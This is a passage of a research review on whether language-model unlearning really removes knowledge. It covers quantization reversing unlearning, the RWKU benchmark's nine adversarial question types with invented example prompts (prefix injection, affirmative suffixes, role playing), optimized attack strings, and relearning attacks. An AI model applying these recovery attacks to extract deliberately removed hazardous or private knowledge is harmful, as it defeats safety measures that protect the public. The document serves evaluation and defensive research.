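A common way to quantize weights is to take a block of them, divide the range into equal steps and round each weight to the nearest step. In the formula that Zhang and colleagues use, the step size is

Δ = (largest absolute weight in the block) / 2<sup>*N*−1</sup>

for *N* bits. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8. The step is then 0.8 / 8 = 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.8 / 128 = 0.00625 at 8 bits. Now take a weight that is 0.237 in the target model and 0.229 after unlearning.

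| | Target model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.237 | 0.229 |
| 8 bits | 38 steps = 0.2375 | 37 steps = 0.23125 |
| 4 bits | 2 steps = 0.2 | 2 steps = 0.2 |

Quantizing to 8 bits preserves the change in the weight, with slight distortion. At 4 bits, the weight is the same in both models. If this happens across the network, the quantized unlearned model is nearly identical to the quantized target model.

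A change smaller than the step size can survive quantization if it moves a weight across a rounding boundary, so Zhang and colleagues are a little too strict when they write that a change has to exceed the step size. With a step size of 0.1, for example, 0.251 rounds to 0.3 and 0.249 to 0.2. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of 0.008 will move about 8% of them across one. The two quantized models should therefore be very similar but not identical. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) proposes measuring the share of edited weights that round to a different value than before.

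To protect utility, MUSE's baselines use a low learning rate (10<sup>−5</sup>, compared with a peak of 3×10<sup>−4</sup> when Meta pretrained Llama 3 8B), and the regularizers keep the model close to its original state. The News scores fit the explanation that rounding reverses the resulting small weight changes. At 4 bits, the NPO + KLR model scored within one point of the 4-bit target model on all four measures. Its utility rose from 33.3 to 48.8, so rounding had undone the damage to utility as well as the forgetting.

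### The proposed remedy and its cost

Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, to 10<sup>−4</sup>, to make weight changes large enough to remain after quantization. To limit the harm from these larger changes, they updated only the 1% to 10% of the network's modules where the forgetting loss had the largest gradients. They call this method SURE.

On Books at 4 bits, SURE cut recitation from 75.6 to 16.4 for gradient ascent with KLR and from 70.9 to 16.1 for NPO with KLR, close to the retrained model's 13.6. Utility fell from about 51 to about 35 in both cases. Scores on questions about the novels improved less. With SURE, the 4-bit model unlearned with NPO and KLR still scored 36.9, about the same as the 4-bit target model, so SURE had reduced recitation without removing the facts.

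With gradient ascent and GDR, forgetting was nearly complete and utility on the fan wiki stayed reasonable. But accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 35.1% to 0.2%, and the general trivia score fell from 6.7 to zero. MUSE's utility measure would not have shown these drops, because it only uses questions about the retain set. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SURE is very sensitive to its settings and present it as a first attempt.

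### Replications and counter-evidence

Later results are mixed. *QUAIL* (2026) reports recovery rates above 80% in some settings and adds a training term that keeps the unlearned model's outputs a minimum distance from the target model's. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct rerun of MUSE's baselines and tested the same six methods. It didn't reproduce the effect, although it describes its results as consistent with the original finding. Rounding to 4 bits lowered most forget-set scores or barely changed them. For example, NPO with KLR scored lower on reciting the novels at 4 bits (38.7) than at full precision (51.4).

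This is partly because several of their baselines had forgotten very little, so there was hardly anything to recover. On News, gradient ascent with GDR still scored 52.2 for recitation at full precision, compared with 56.9 for the target model. But gradient ascent with either regularizer had completely stopped reciting the novels, and it still recited nothing at 4 bits. In the 2024 experiments, the KLR version's score had jumped from 13.0 to 75.6. Models trained with the same method can evidently differ a lot depending on the tuning.

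Abitante and colleagues propose training at a higher learning rate with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small set of added ones. They merge the added weights into the model before rounding. The clearest benefit was in utility, which rose from 50.2 to 58.1 for 4-bit NPO with GDR on Books. That model still scored 20.3 for recitation, higher than a model never trained on the novels.

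Researchers testing their own methods mostly report little or no recovery:

- *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) found 8-bit rounding ineffective. At 4 bits there was a marginal effect on Llama-2-7B, none on Gemma-7B, and *more* forgetting on Qwen2-7B.
- *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery on MUSE or WMDP, though 4-bit rounding cost some utility.
- *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) saw its question score on News rise by 9.4 points to 28.8, which is still below the 36.0 that Zhang and colleagues measured for a 4-bit retrained model. On Books, neither forgetting score rose.

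These results are consistent with the original finding, since a method that changes the weights more should survive rounding better. They suggest that quantization tests for one specific weakness. A model can pass because its weights moved far enough, even if the knowledge remains. Rounding also damages models generally, which can hide recovery. When *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applied 4-bit rounding to 150 unlearned models, scores for word overlap and for extracting the forgotten text fell in many of them.

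The effect of rounding also depends on whether it happens before or after LoRA's added weights are merged into the model. *DurableUn* (2026) simulated 4-bit rounding of the added weights on TOFU. Of seven baselines, gradient difference produced the most forgetting and then the worst recovery of forgotten knowledge, by a factor of 18.9. The paper restricts this result to models whose added weights are still separate, because merged models behaved differently. Its main comparison uses a single random seed.

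Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, offer another explanation. They argue that unlearning leaves a model in a narrow valley of the forgetting loss, where almost any small disturbance of the weights undoes the forgetting. Rounding is one such disturbance. Their plots of the loss around an unlearned News model show a much sharper valley for forgetting than for retained knowledge. Both explanations could be true, but a sharp valley alone wouldn't lead one to expect a 4-bit model that matches the 4-bit target on every measure. (Their figures for the failure itself, a rise from 13% to 54% on News, reuse the 2024 baseline scores and so don't count as a replication.)

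Their remedy simulates rounding during training for the most sensitive weights (about 0.1%) and updates only the layers that matter most for forgetting. For gradient ascent with GDR on News, the resulting 4-bit model scored 28.3 on questions about the forgotten articles, versus 34.6 for SURE. That gap is about as large as the sampling error Lee and colleagues report for such scores. Utility was 32.8, close to SURE's 32.0 but well below the 46.5 of a 4-bit retrained model.

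## RWKU: a suite released with rephrasing attacks

A month before MUSE appeared, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), short for Real-World Knowledge Unlearning. The benchmark tests how well methods make a model forget what it knows about famous people, and more than half of its questions about them are attacks, or attempts to recover that knowledge. The attacks use the kinds of rewording and hints that Lynch and colleagues had tried on the Harry Potter model four months earlier. Because they are part of the dataset, anyone who runs the full benchmark gets an adversarial score without designing their own attacks.

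### Forgetting a person by name

Jin and colleagues sorted a public ranking of famous people by Wikipedia page views and kept the top 200. Language models already know about these people from pretraining. The benchmark supplies the original model and the person's name, usually with a one-line description, but no text for the unlearning method to train on. Jin and colleagues leave out this text because feeding private or copyrighted text back to a model could leak it again, and because nobody can find every page from which a model learned about someone like Stephen King.

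Most methods need training text, so Jin and colleagues told the model that it knew the person very well and asked it for a short biography. These biographies include the model's mistakes (one dates King's first novel, *Carrie*, a year too early), but they may match its memory better than Wikipedia does. With gradient ascent on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, the biographies lowered the overall forgetting score from 51.8 to 21.6, while Wikipedia text lowered it only to 42.2. On Llama 3 8B, the two kinds of text caused equal forgetting, but the biographies damaged related knowledge less.

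GPT-4 wrote the test questions from Wikipedia passages. Jin and colleagues kept the ones that Llama 3 8B could answer and checked them by hand. This left 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 direct questions and 6,984 adversarial questions.

### The six baseline methods

Two of the baselines leave the weights alone, and the other four train the model:

- In-context unlearning adds a prompt that tells the model to answer as if it had never known about the person.
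- Representation engineering compares the model's activations when a prompt says it knows nothing about the person with those when a prompt says it knows them well. It then adds the difference to the activations while the model answers.
- Gradient ascent makes the biography less probable.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer an invented biography to the accurate one.
- NPO uses only the accurate biography, as the rejected text.
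- Rejection tuning trains the model to answer questions about the person with versions of "I don't know", taken from TOFU.

Jin and colleagues ran the four training methods both on all the weights and with LoRA.

### Nine kinds of adversarial question

The examples below are about Petra Holm, the invented novelist from earlier, who is now famous for an invented novel called *The Salt Road*.

| Attack | What it does | Invented example |
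|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection | Puts a request or command before the question | "Answer this one directly. Where was Petra Holm born?" |
| Affirmative suffix | Adds the start of a willing reply | "Where was Petra Holm born? Of course, the city is" |
| Role playing | Gives the model a role | "You are a historian of Norwegian literature. Where was Petra Holm born?" |
| Multiple choice | Offers options | "Was Petra Holm born in Bergen, Bodø, Oslo or Tromsø?" |
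| Reverse query | Makes the person the answer | "Which novelist wrote *The Salt Road*?" |
| Synonym manipulation | Replaces names and key terms | "What is the hometown of the author of *The Salt Road*?" |
| Background hint | Supplies related facts first | "Petra Holm grew up north of the Arctic Circle. Where was she born?" |
| In-context learning | Shows a solved question first | "What was Petra Holm's first novel? *The Salt Road*. Where was she born?" |
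| Cross-lingual | Asks in another language | "¿Dónde nació Petra Holm?" |

The attack types overlap in practice. One sample question in the paper is labelled prefix injection but is also a reverse query, because it asks who wrote both *Misery* and *The Shining*. Jin and colleagues report that prefix injection, affirmative suffixes, multiple choice and reverse queries were the most effective attacks, though the overlap makes it hard to tell which attack is responsible.

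Some questions also test the wrong knowledge. Of the seven adversarial samples the paper prints for Stephen King, two have the answer "William Golding", because Golding's *Lord of the Flies* influenced King. A model that had forgotten King perfectly should still answer both correctly, and the benchmark would count this as a failure to forget.

### Related knowledge and general ability

To measure damage to related knowledge, Jin and colleagues wrote 11,379 questions about subjects linked from each person's Wikipedia page. A model that has unlearned King should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. These questions are all either fill-in-the-blank or direct questions, and none of them include attacks.

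RWKU measures general ability by the model's scores on hard reasoning problems, general trivia, MMLU and TruthfulQA, and by the variety of word sequences in its replies, which falls when the model repeats itself. RWKU also includes four membership inference methods. The main one compares the model's loss on text about the person with its loss on unrelated text.

Jin and colleagues report that almost all methods trained on biographies written by the model itself failed the membership test. On Llama 3, gradient ascent on these biographies raised the loss score for text about the person from 227 to only 259. Gradient ascent on Wikipedia text raised it to 1,641, although the two versions had nearly the same forgetting score. The membership test may therefore depend mainly on whether a method was trained on passages similar to those in the test.

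### Plain and adversarial scores

Jin and colleagues unlearned one person at a time and averaged the results over 100 people. The forgetting score is ROUGE-L recall, a form of the word-overlap score that MUSE uses. Each cell gives the Llama 3 score first and the Phi-3 score second. Lower is better in the first three score columns, and higher is better in the last.

| Method | Blanks | Direct questions | Adversarial questions | Related knowledge |
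|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 85.9 / 47.1 | 76.4 / 47.4 | 77.7 / 55.8 | 90.7 / 58.3 |
| In-context unlearning | 26.2 / 45.2 | 1.9 / 34.6 | 10.3 / 32.2 | 55.7 / 54.0 |
| Representation engineering | 29.8 / – | 33.6 / – | 37.8 / – | 42.6 / – |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 / 17.8 | 31.6 / 14.3 | 46.7 / 26.3 | 79.0 / 50.2 |
| Gradient ascent, LoRA | 67.0 / 40.5 | 53.2 / 37.8 | 61.8 / 49.5 | 85.3 / 56.7 |
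| Gradient ascent, Wikipedia text | 40.7 / 37.1 | 36.5 / 37.9 | 43.7 / 46.4 | 68.1 / 54.6 |
| Gradient ascent, Wikipedia text, LoRA | 70.3 / 46.2 | 65.6 / 47.5 | 67.8 / 55.8 | 77.5 / 57.4 |
| DPO | 46.3 / 25.0 | 38.5 / 19.1 | 41.6 / 29.9 | 55.2 / 40.1 |
| DPO, LoRA | 75.3 / 44.1 | 65.4 / 45.6 | 68.6 / 54.9 | 85.6 / 57.7 |
| NPO | 33.4 / 22.5 | 21.0 / 16.9 | 24.8 / 27.3 | 72.6 / 51.3 |
| NPO, LoRA | 75.1 / – | 64.3 / – | 69.0 / – | 86.7 / – |
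| Rejection tuning | 72.7 / 47.6 | 13.4 / 46.6 | 22.8 / 55.4 | 67.4 / 58.8 |
| Rejection tuning, LoRA | 85.4 / – | 49.6 / – | 53.2 / – | 81.9 / – |

Gradient ascent on all the weights shows the largest gap between direct and adversarial questions. It left 41% of the original score on direct questions and 60% on adversarial ones for Llama 3, and 30% and 47% for Phi-3. In-context unlearning appeared almost complete on Llama 3's direct questions, with a score of 1.9, but the score rose to 10.3 on adversarial ones. NPO resisted the attacks well on Llama 3 but less well on Phi-3. Most of the LoRA versions had barely forgotten anything, even on direct questions.

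On Llama 3, rejection tuning did reasonably well on direct and adversarial questions but scored 72.7 on fill-in-the-blank sentences, which aren't attacks but revealed far more than the adversarial questions did. The method trained the model on questions paired with refusals, and a sentence with a gap doesn't look like a question.

The Phi-3 gaps are harder to interpret. Phi-3 already scored 8.4 points higher on adversarial questions than on direct ones before any unlearning, and 12.0 points higher after gradient ascent. Part of the gap may come from guessing on multiple-choice questions and from hints that make some answers easier, rather than from recovered memory. There is no retrained model to use as a comparison, so the size of that part is unknown.

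The scoring can also be wrong. When asked to name Conrad Hilton's great-granddaughter, an NPO model wrongly chose Paris Bennett, a singer, and added that Hilton had founded the Hilton hotels. The reply would count as a complete leak because it contains "Paris" and then "Hilton". Another NPO reply does leak the answer. Asked which school Taylor Swift went to in Wyomissing, the model gave the school's correct name but insisted that Taylor Lautner had gone there instead.

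Jin and colleagues called gradient ascent, NPO and in-context unlearning relatively good, but they did not present any baseline as a solution. They told their conference audience that existing methods are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. RWKU's own tests revealed this weakness in its baselines before outside researchers did.

### What a fixed list of attacks misses

RWKU's attacks change only the prompt, so a good adversarial score doesn't rule out recovery by fine-tuning or by the 4-bit rounding described in the previous section. RWKU also uses the same prompts for every model, unlike those Gupta and colleagues used on TOFU.

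*Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), written by six of RWKU's nine authors and released two months after it, describes handwritten attack prompts as often ineffective. Its authors replaced them with strings found by a search similar to GCG, and tested these on ten Llama 3 models, each of which had unlearned a different person with NPO. Strings optimized only on questions about other people can't contain the answers, but they still beat a set of fixed attacks written by GPT-4. Strings optimized on the original model worked nearly as well as those optimized on the unlearned one, so an attacker doesn't need the unlearned model's weights.

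The abstract's claim that the attack recovers knowledge in 55.2% of questions probably overstates the attack's effect. The largest gain over no attack was 15.25 points, and in the paper's main results NPO scored 39.0 on direct questions without any attack. Most of the 55.2% therefore seems to be knowledge that was accessible without the attack.

Yuan and colleagues also trained models to resist attack by combining NPO with disturbances to their activations, much as Sheshadri and colleagues had done for the Harry Potter books. On Llama 3, this lowered the adversarial score from 35.3 to 12.0 and the direct-question score from 39.0 to 14.7, but the score for related knowledge also fell, from 75.1 to 63.3. The optimized strings raised scores only about half as much on these models.

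That training used general disturbances, not RWKU's prompts, so some of the improvement may carry over to other attacks. But a developer could also train against the benchmark itself, because the questions are public and the paper prints the instructions GPT-4 followed to write them. The developer could generate thousands of similar role-playing and multiple-choice questions, train the model to refuse them, and get a low adversarial score without removing any knowledge.

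RWKU's attacks are also fairly mild. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) made Phi-3 forget ten people at once and then asked each plain question in nine rewordings. They tried each rewording alone and again after three example questions with answers on retained topics. They counted a fact as remembered if any reply was right. A language model judged the replies instead of a word-overlap score, so these figures are percentages of correct answers.

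| Method | Direct questions, asked once | RWKU's adversarial questions | Direct questions, any rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 61.1 | 63.8 | 78.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 40.5 | 54.3 | 68.7 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 12.7 | 22.1 |
| DPO | 28.2 | 30.0 | 42.0 |
| NPO | 24.4 | 35.3 | 50.4 |

After unlearning with gradient difference, which is not one of RWKU's own baselines, the adversarial questions still recovered some of the knowledge, and ordinary rewordings recovered more. Asking each question only once had made the erasure seem complete.

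Singh and colleagues conclude that RWKU's adversarial set is weaker than their test. This is true of the raw scores, but their test gives the model many chances at each fact, which also raised the original model's score by 17.5 points. Measured as a share of the original model's score, their test's advantage is real for some methods and very small for others. NPO kept 55% on RWKU's adversarial questions and 64% on the rewordings, while gradient ascent kept 85% and 87%. Singh and colleagues were also testing their own method, which scored 6.1 on the reworded questions. Plain gradient ascent scored lower only when it did far more damage.

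A low score also doesn't show why the model failed to answer. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) trained models with four different reward rules, and all four lowered RWKU's forgetting score. In separate tests, some of these models gave broad answers that leaked little, while others refused nearly everything.

Jin and colleagues named gradient-based attacks as future work, and their conference slides promised a harder RWKU 2.0.

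### Whether later papers report the adversarial score

Of eleven papers from 2025 and 2026 that use RWKU, seven include the adversarial questions in their evaluation. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) plots the adversarial score after each of 200 training epochs. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) and *GONE* (2026) report it next to the non-adversarial scores, as RWKU does. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) also list the adversarial questions among their tests. In three runs that *Confess What You Know* (2026) reports with forget data in RWKU's style, the adversarial score was 4 to 7 points above the direct-question score, so reporting it separately still adds information.

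The seventh, *Learning What to Forget* (2026), describes the column as the worst response across all the attack types. RWKU's own adversarial score averages over separate questions, many about different facts, which makes it a much easier test to pass.

The other four papers give the adversarial questions less prominence or leave them out. Singh and colleagues use their own rewordings in the main results and the adversarial set only for comparison. *RepSelect* measures robustness on the fill-in-the-blank questions, whose format is closest to the text that the model unlearned. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) reports broader scores for forgetting and leakage, and *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* combines the scores on the forgetting questions into one number in its main results.

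RWKU's utility scores also need careful interpretation. The benchmark supplies no retain text, so *GONE* built its retain set from up to 3,000 of RWKU's own utility questions. *GONE*'s utility results therefore partly measure how well the model does on material it was trained on.

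## Fine-tuning on some facts and testing on others

RWKU's attacks can give a model a hint, but they don't change its weights. A relearning attack does, so it may add knowledge to the model as well as recover knowledge already there. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) proposed distinguishing the two by fine-tuning unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and testing them on the others. For facts from pretraining, this recovered at least 88% of the accuracy before unlearning. In June 2025, Feng and colleagues argued that many recovery tests, including some described in earlier sections, can't support the conclusions researchers had drawn from them.

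### Three explanations for a higher score

Suppose an unlearned model answers 28% of multiple-choice questions about Petra Holm correctly, and 60% after some fine-tuning. The facts may have remained in its weights. The fine-tuning text may have taught them, either by stating them or by giving clues, as an article about writers from Tromsø could. Or the fine-tuning may only have stopped the model from refusing to answer.

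A model that stops refusing questions can score higher even if the knowledge is gone. If refusals count as wrong answers, as they did for Doshi and Stickland, a model that starts guessing among four options can gain up to 25 points. If the model still has the facts, it will get them right once it starts answering, which means its forgetting was shallow.

Earlier attacks used few examples or few training steps to limit the risk that fine-tuning would teach the model the facts again instead of recovering them. Deeb and Roger object that this leaves no baseline, because nobody knows how quickly a model without the knowledge would have learned it. Where a retrained model exists, its learning speed can serve as the baseline. A forgetting method that only slows fine-tuning would also look like real removal in such tests.

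### How the held-out test works

The test has five steps:

1. Collect facts that the target model knows and that don't help anyone guess one another.
2. Apply the forgetting method to all of them.
3. Split them into a larger group, T, and a smaller group, V.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
5. Ask it about V.

The forgetting method treated T and V the same way. If it only taught the model to avoid questions about these facts, training on T should also stop the model from avoiding questions about V. T contains none of the answers to V, and the facts are independent, so the attacker can train on hundreds of them without teaching the model the others.

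Deeb and Roger define removal by imagining that a fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Had it dated from 1949, the target model would have read different text and ended up with slightly different weights. If a forgetting method has removed the date, the unlearned model's weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases:

*I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0

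Here *Y* is the correct answer, θ is the target model's weights, *U* is the forgetting method, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable gives about another. Accuracy on V stands in for this quantity. High accuracy means that the weights still held information about the answers. Low accuracy is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because each fact might be hidden in a different place in the weights, in which case training on T wouldn't uncover V.

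A reader of Roger's post about the paper, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, wondered whether the test is too strict. Removing Harry Potter cleanly from a model might leave a gap that reflects what was removed, and a little related text might then let the model recover it. Roger replied that such a gap would leave little confidence that an attacker, or the model itself, couldn't use it to work out the answers. His reply seems right under the definition above, since a gap that determines the answers is information about them.

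### The facts and the controls

Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts:

| Set | Where the model learned it | Example | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Pretraining | Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 | Educational web pages |
| MMLU | Pretraining | The moving-coil circuit of a dynamometer wattmeter should have high resistance | Five other categories of MMLU |
| WMDP-Deduped | Pretraining | Linux's "seccomp" mode restricts a process's system calls | Educational web pages |
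| Random Birthdays | Fine-tuning | Aidan Li was born in 1965 | Categories of MMLU |

WMDP needed the most work because some of its questions overlap. Two, for example, ask for the main purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. A strict filter cut the biology and cybersecurity questions from 3,260 to 785. MMLU's subjects were grouped into ten categories with little in common. Four were given to the attacker and one was held out.

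Most experiments used Llama 3 8B and three forgetting methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on random incorrect answers, which teaches the model a false sentence for each wrong option. All three methods trained the model on plain sentences that GPT-4o had written from the questions, while the attack and the final test used multiple choice. For the main results, Deeb and Roger set each method's strength so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

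The attacker fine-tuned the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 held-out questions. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, kept the best score from six passes through the data, and averaged over two splits. Choosing the best setting on the held-out questions inflates the scores somewhat. Deeb and Roger estimate the sampling error at up to 5.5 points.

To measure how much a model could learn from the attack itself, they ran it on one that had never seen the birthdays. That model got at most 31.2% right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They also tested the attack on a model that certainly retained the knowledge. They trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays, reaching 98% accuracy, and then applied gradient difference only to the second half, so the first half kept everything it had learned. Accuracy on the birthdays fell to 32%, but fine-tuning on some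 of them raised accuracy on the held-out ones to 92%.

The pretrained facts have no equivalent of the 31.2% control, because that would require a model that had never been trained on them. The case for their independence therefore depends on how Deeb and Roger built the sets.

### The recovery rate

Deeb and Roger summarize each result as a ratio:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the target model after training on T)

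Suppose the target model scores 68% on V before training on T and 70% after, while the unlearned model scores 30% before and 63% after. The recovery rate is 63 / 70, or 90%. Both models are fine-tuned on T, so any benefit from practicing the quiz format raises both the numerator and the denominator.

A model that knew nothing and guessed would have a recovery rate of 25 / 70, or 36%, so complete removal does not correspond to a rate of zero. The formula doesn't include the 30%, so a method that never lowered the score would also have a recovery rate near 100%.

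*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reuses the test but defines recovery as the score after the attack minus the score before it, which gives 33 points in this example. Recovery figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

### What came back

For the facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. Gradient difference and RMU had clearly lowered accuracy on Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped, and the attack restored it to near its original level. Training on random incorrect answers had lowered accuracy less, so its high recovery rate partly reflects how little knowledge it had hidden. Correcting for random guessing lowers the 88% figure but doesn't change the conclusion. For example, if the target model scores 70%, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores 61.6% after the attack, which is 81% of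 the target model's lead over random guessing.

Deeb and Roger also attacked the RMU version of Zephyr that WMDP's creators had released, and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives exact scores for a similar experiment, which applied RMU to Llama 3.1 8B and then attacked the model with a further-filtered version of WMDP-Deduped. On cybersecurity, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 28.7% after unlearning and returned to 54.6% after the attack. On biology, it fell from 64.0% to 26.7% and returned to only 49.8%. But unlearning biology also cut the model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%, far more damage than Deeb and Roger allowed in their main results, so the smaller recovery may just mean that the model had become worse at answering questions.

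### The birthdays that stayed forgotten

On Random Birthdays, by contrast, gradient difference and training on incorrect answers each kept recovery below 35%, about what one would expect from a model that had never seen the birthdays. Recovery was high only after RMU.

The first version of the paper reported the opposite, that the attack recovered the forgotten information. Some names in the original dataset appeared more than once with different birthdays. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Roger wrote that unlearning seemed to have removed this information from the weights. He concluded that benchmarks like TOFU, which teach a model synthetic facts by fine-tuning, probably overestimate how reliable unlearning is. He cautioned that this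 was one dataset, though the result held across several training runs.

It isn't clear whether the birthdays were easy to remove because they were invented or because the model learned them by fine-tuning. Roger thought it was probably a bit of both. Another reader suggested that random birthdays are unconnected to anything else, so the model stores each one in isolation and training on some can't revive the others. Roger found this plausible but pointed out that exact years of historical events seem isolated too. If isolation were the explanation, the facts in Years should have been harder to recover than those in WMDP or MMLU, and they weren't. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning changes a model only shallowly. Chew and colleagues similarly describe many unlearning algorithms as fine-tuning in reverse, which may be a fairly easy way to undo recent training.

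This adds to the doubt about whether good scores on TOFU and MUSE carry over to pretrained knowledge, and extends it to scores under a relearning attack. Failures on these benchmarks are still informative, because if fine-tuned knowledge is easier to remove, a method that leaves it recoverable has failed the easier task. RMU's result on the birthdays also shows that fine-tuned facts are not always easy to remove. The size of the overestimate on either benchmark is unknown, because neither is much like a list of random dates. TOFU's fictitious authors have names that suggest where they were born, and MUSE's novels repeat the same characters for hundreds of pages.

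### When the test teaches the answers

Feng and colleagues cite Deeb and Roger but didn't examine their test. Feng's group experimented with relearning attacks and optimized prompts on WMDP and TOFU. They objected that such tests can add information to the model, exploit accidental patterns in the data, and give different results depending on how the model is asked.

The TOFU experiment involved no unlearning. The researchers wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each invented author, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it couldn't have known any of the authors. Accuracy on the held-out questions still rose significantly, within a range of roughly 47% to 60%, even though questions about one author should not help with another. A relearning attack that trains on TOFU's retain set could therefore raise the score on the forget set without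 recovering any forgotten knowledge.

Other evidence suggests that TOFU's facts are not independent. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that TOFU's own retrained model often gives correct answers about authors it has never seen, including some that would be hard to infer. Still, the Phi-1.5 experiment doesn't show what the model learned. It may have picked up patterns in how the authors' lives were written, or just become better at multiple-choice questions. The birthdays control suggests that well-chosen facts largely avoid the problem, since a model that didn't know the birthdays reached only 31.2% after training on far more questions.

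Prompts can add information too. Feng and colleagues examined the 100-token prompt that Łucki and colleagues had optimized against RMU. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, it can carry

100 × log<sub>2</sub>(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

Picking one of four options takes 2 bits. With the prompt, the RMU model got nearly 55% of about 1,300 questions right, and those answers amount to

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

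So the prompt could in principle hold all the answers the model got right, but a search run on six questions had no obvious way to put the answers to the other questions into it.

Another experiment by Feng and colleagues casts more doubt on the attack. They overtrained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology questions and used seven of them to optimize a prompt on that model. The prompt then raised the score of the ordinary version, which had not been trained on the questions or put through unlearning, from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that the prompt injected knowledge about the forget set. But they didn't compare it with a prompt optimized on a model that hadn't been trained on the answers, so it may instead have helped a small model use knowledge it already had. Either way, an optimized prompt can add 14 points when there is no unlearning to undo, and part of the 24-point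 gain on RMU may have the same cause.

### When the result depends on how one asks

The standard WMDP score compares only the probabilities of the four option letters. Another method leaves out the options and picks the answer whose text has the highest average log-probability per token. For a question about which animal a study used to assess chronic renal insufficiency, standard scoring checks whether "C" is the most probable letter, and text scoring checks whether "Rats" is the highest-scoring answer.

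The scoring method affects the measured results of relearning attacks. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned RMU and NPO models on up to 50 examples. The models tended to regain the original accuracy when scored by answer letter but not when scored by answer text, and the gap was largest for NPO.

For the optimized prompt, Feng and colleagues compared letter scores with answers that the model wrote freely:

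| Zephyr-7B on WMDP biology | Right letter | Right answer in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4% | 59.7% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 10.6% |
| RMU with optimized prompt | 53.9% | 26.3% |

They conclude that the attack offers little improvement in written answers. That seems too harsh, because the score more than doubled on a task where guessing scores almost nothing. Still, by the first measure the attack recovered 70% of what RMU had removed, and by the second only 32%. The difference fits Łucki and colleagues' warning that their prompts often restored fluent conversation without restoring correct answers.

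A relearning attack can also understate what a model knows. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned two models, an NPO model that had unlearned from multiple-choice questions and an RMU model that had unlearned from documents, on retain data in each format. Recovery tended to take fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning, so an attacker who doesn't know that format may give up too early. Matched formats can't explain the large recoveries that Deeb and Roger found, because their models unlearned from sentences and were retrained on quizzes.

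The last experiment applied a memorization test called the adversarial compression ratio, which is the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. A ratio above 1 means that the prompt is shorter than the text. Feng and colleagues searched for a short suffix for each of 100 biology questions and counted how often it made the model give the right answer:

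| What counts as success | Original model | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right letter is the most probable of the four | 98% | 93% | 86% |
| The right letter is the most probable of all tokens | 90% | 42% | 47% |
| The model writes the text of the right answer | 31% | 25% | 43% |

Unlearning achieved little by the first measure and a great deal by the second, but by the third, NPO made the answers easier to extract. With only 100 questions, the differences in the last row could easily be chance or close to it. The compression ratios for written answers suggest instead that NPO made extraction harder. The median was 1.58 after NPO, compared with 2.50 for the original model, which means that the answers needed longer prompts after NPO.

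The first row supports the objection, though for a reason that has little to do with unlearning. The original model normally gets 64% of these questions right, so a 98% success rate must include many answers it didn't know. A suffix optimized separately for each question only has to convey which of four letters to choose.

Feng and colleagues draw two principles from these results. *Minimal information injection* means that a test should add as little information to the model as possible, and they want researchers to state a budget for what the attacker may add. *Downstream task awareness* means that tests should cover the ways people will really use the model, with leakage reported for each answer format. They also recommend memorization tests as a high bar, since a positive result is strong evidence that knowledge remains, though a negative result is inconclusive.

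### Which recovery results survive

The objection affects earlier results very unevenly:

| Earlier result | What the test may have added | After the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the Harry Potter model on 8,000 sentences | Text from the books themselves | Weakened |
| Fine-tuning on WMDP's whole cybersecurity forget set | The forgotten subject matter | Weakened |
| Optimized prompt on RMU | Better use of multiple choice, perhaps some answers | Amount recovered is doubtful |
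| Misleading prompts on TOFU models | Room for guesswork, with no retrained model for comparison | Rates weakened; detailed correct answers still count |
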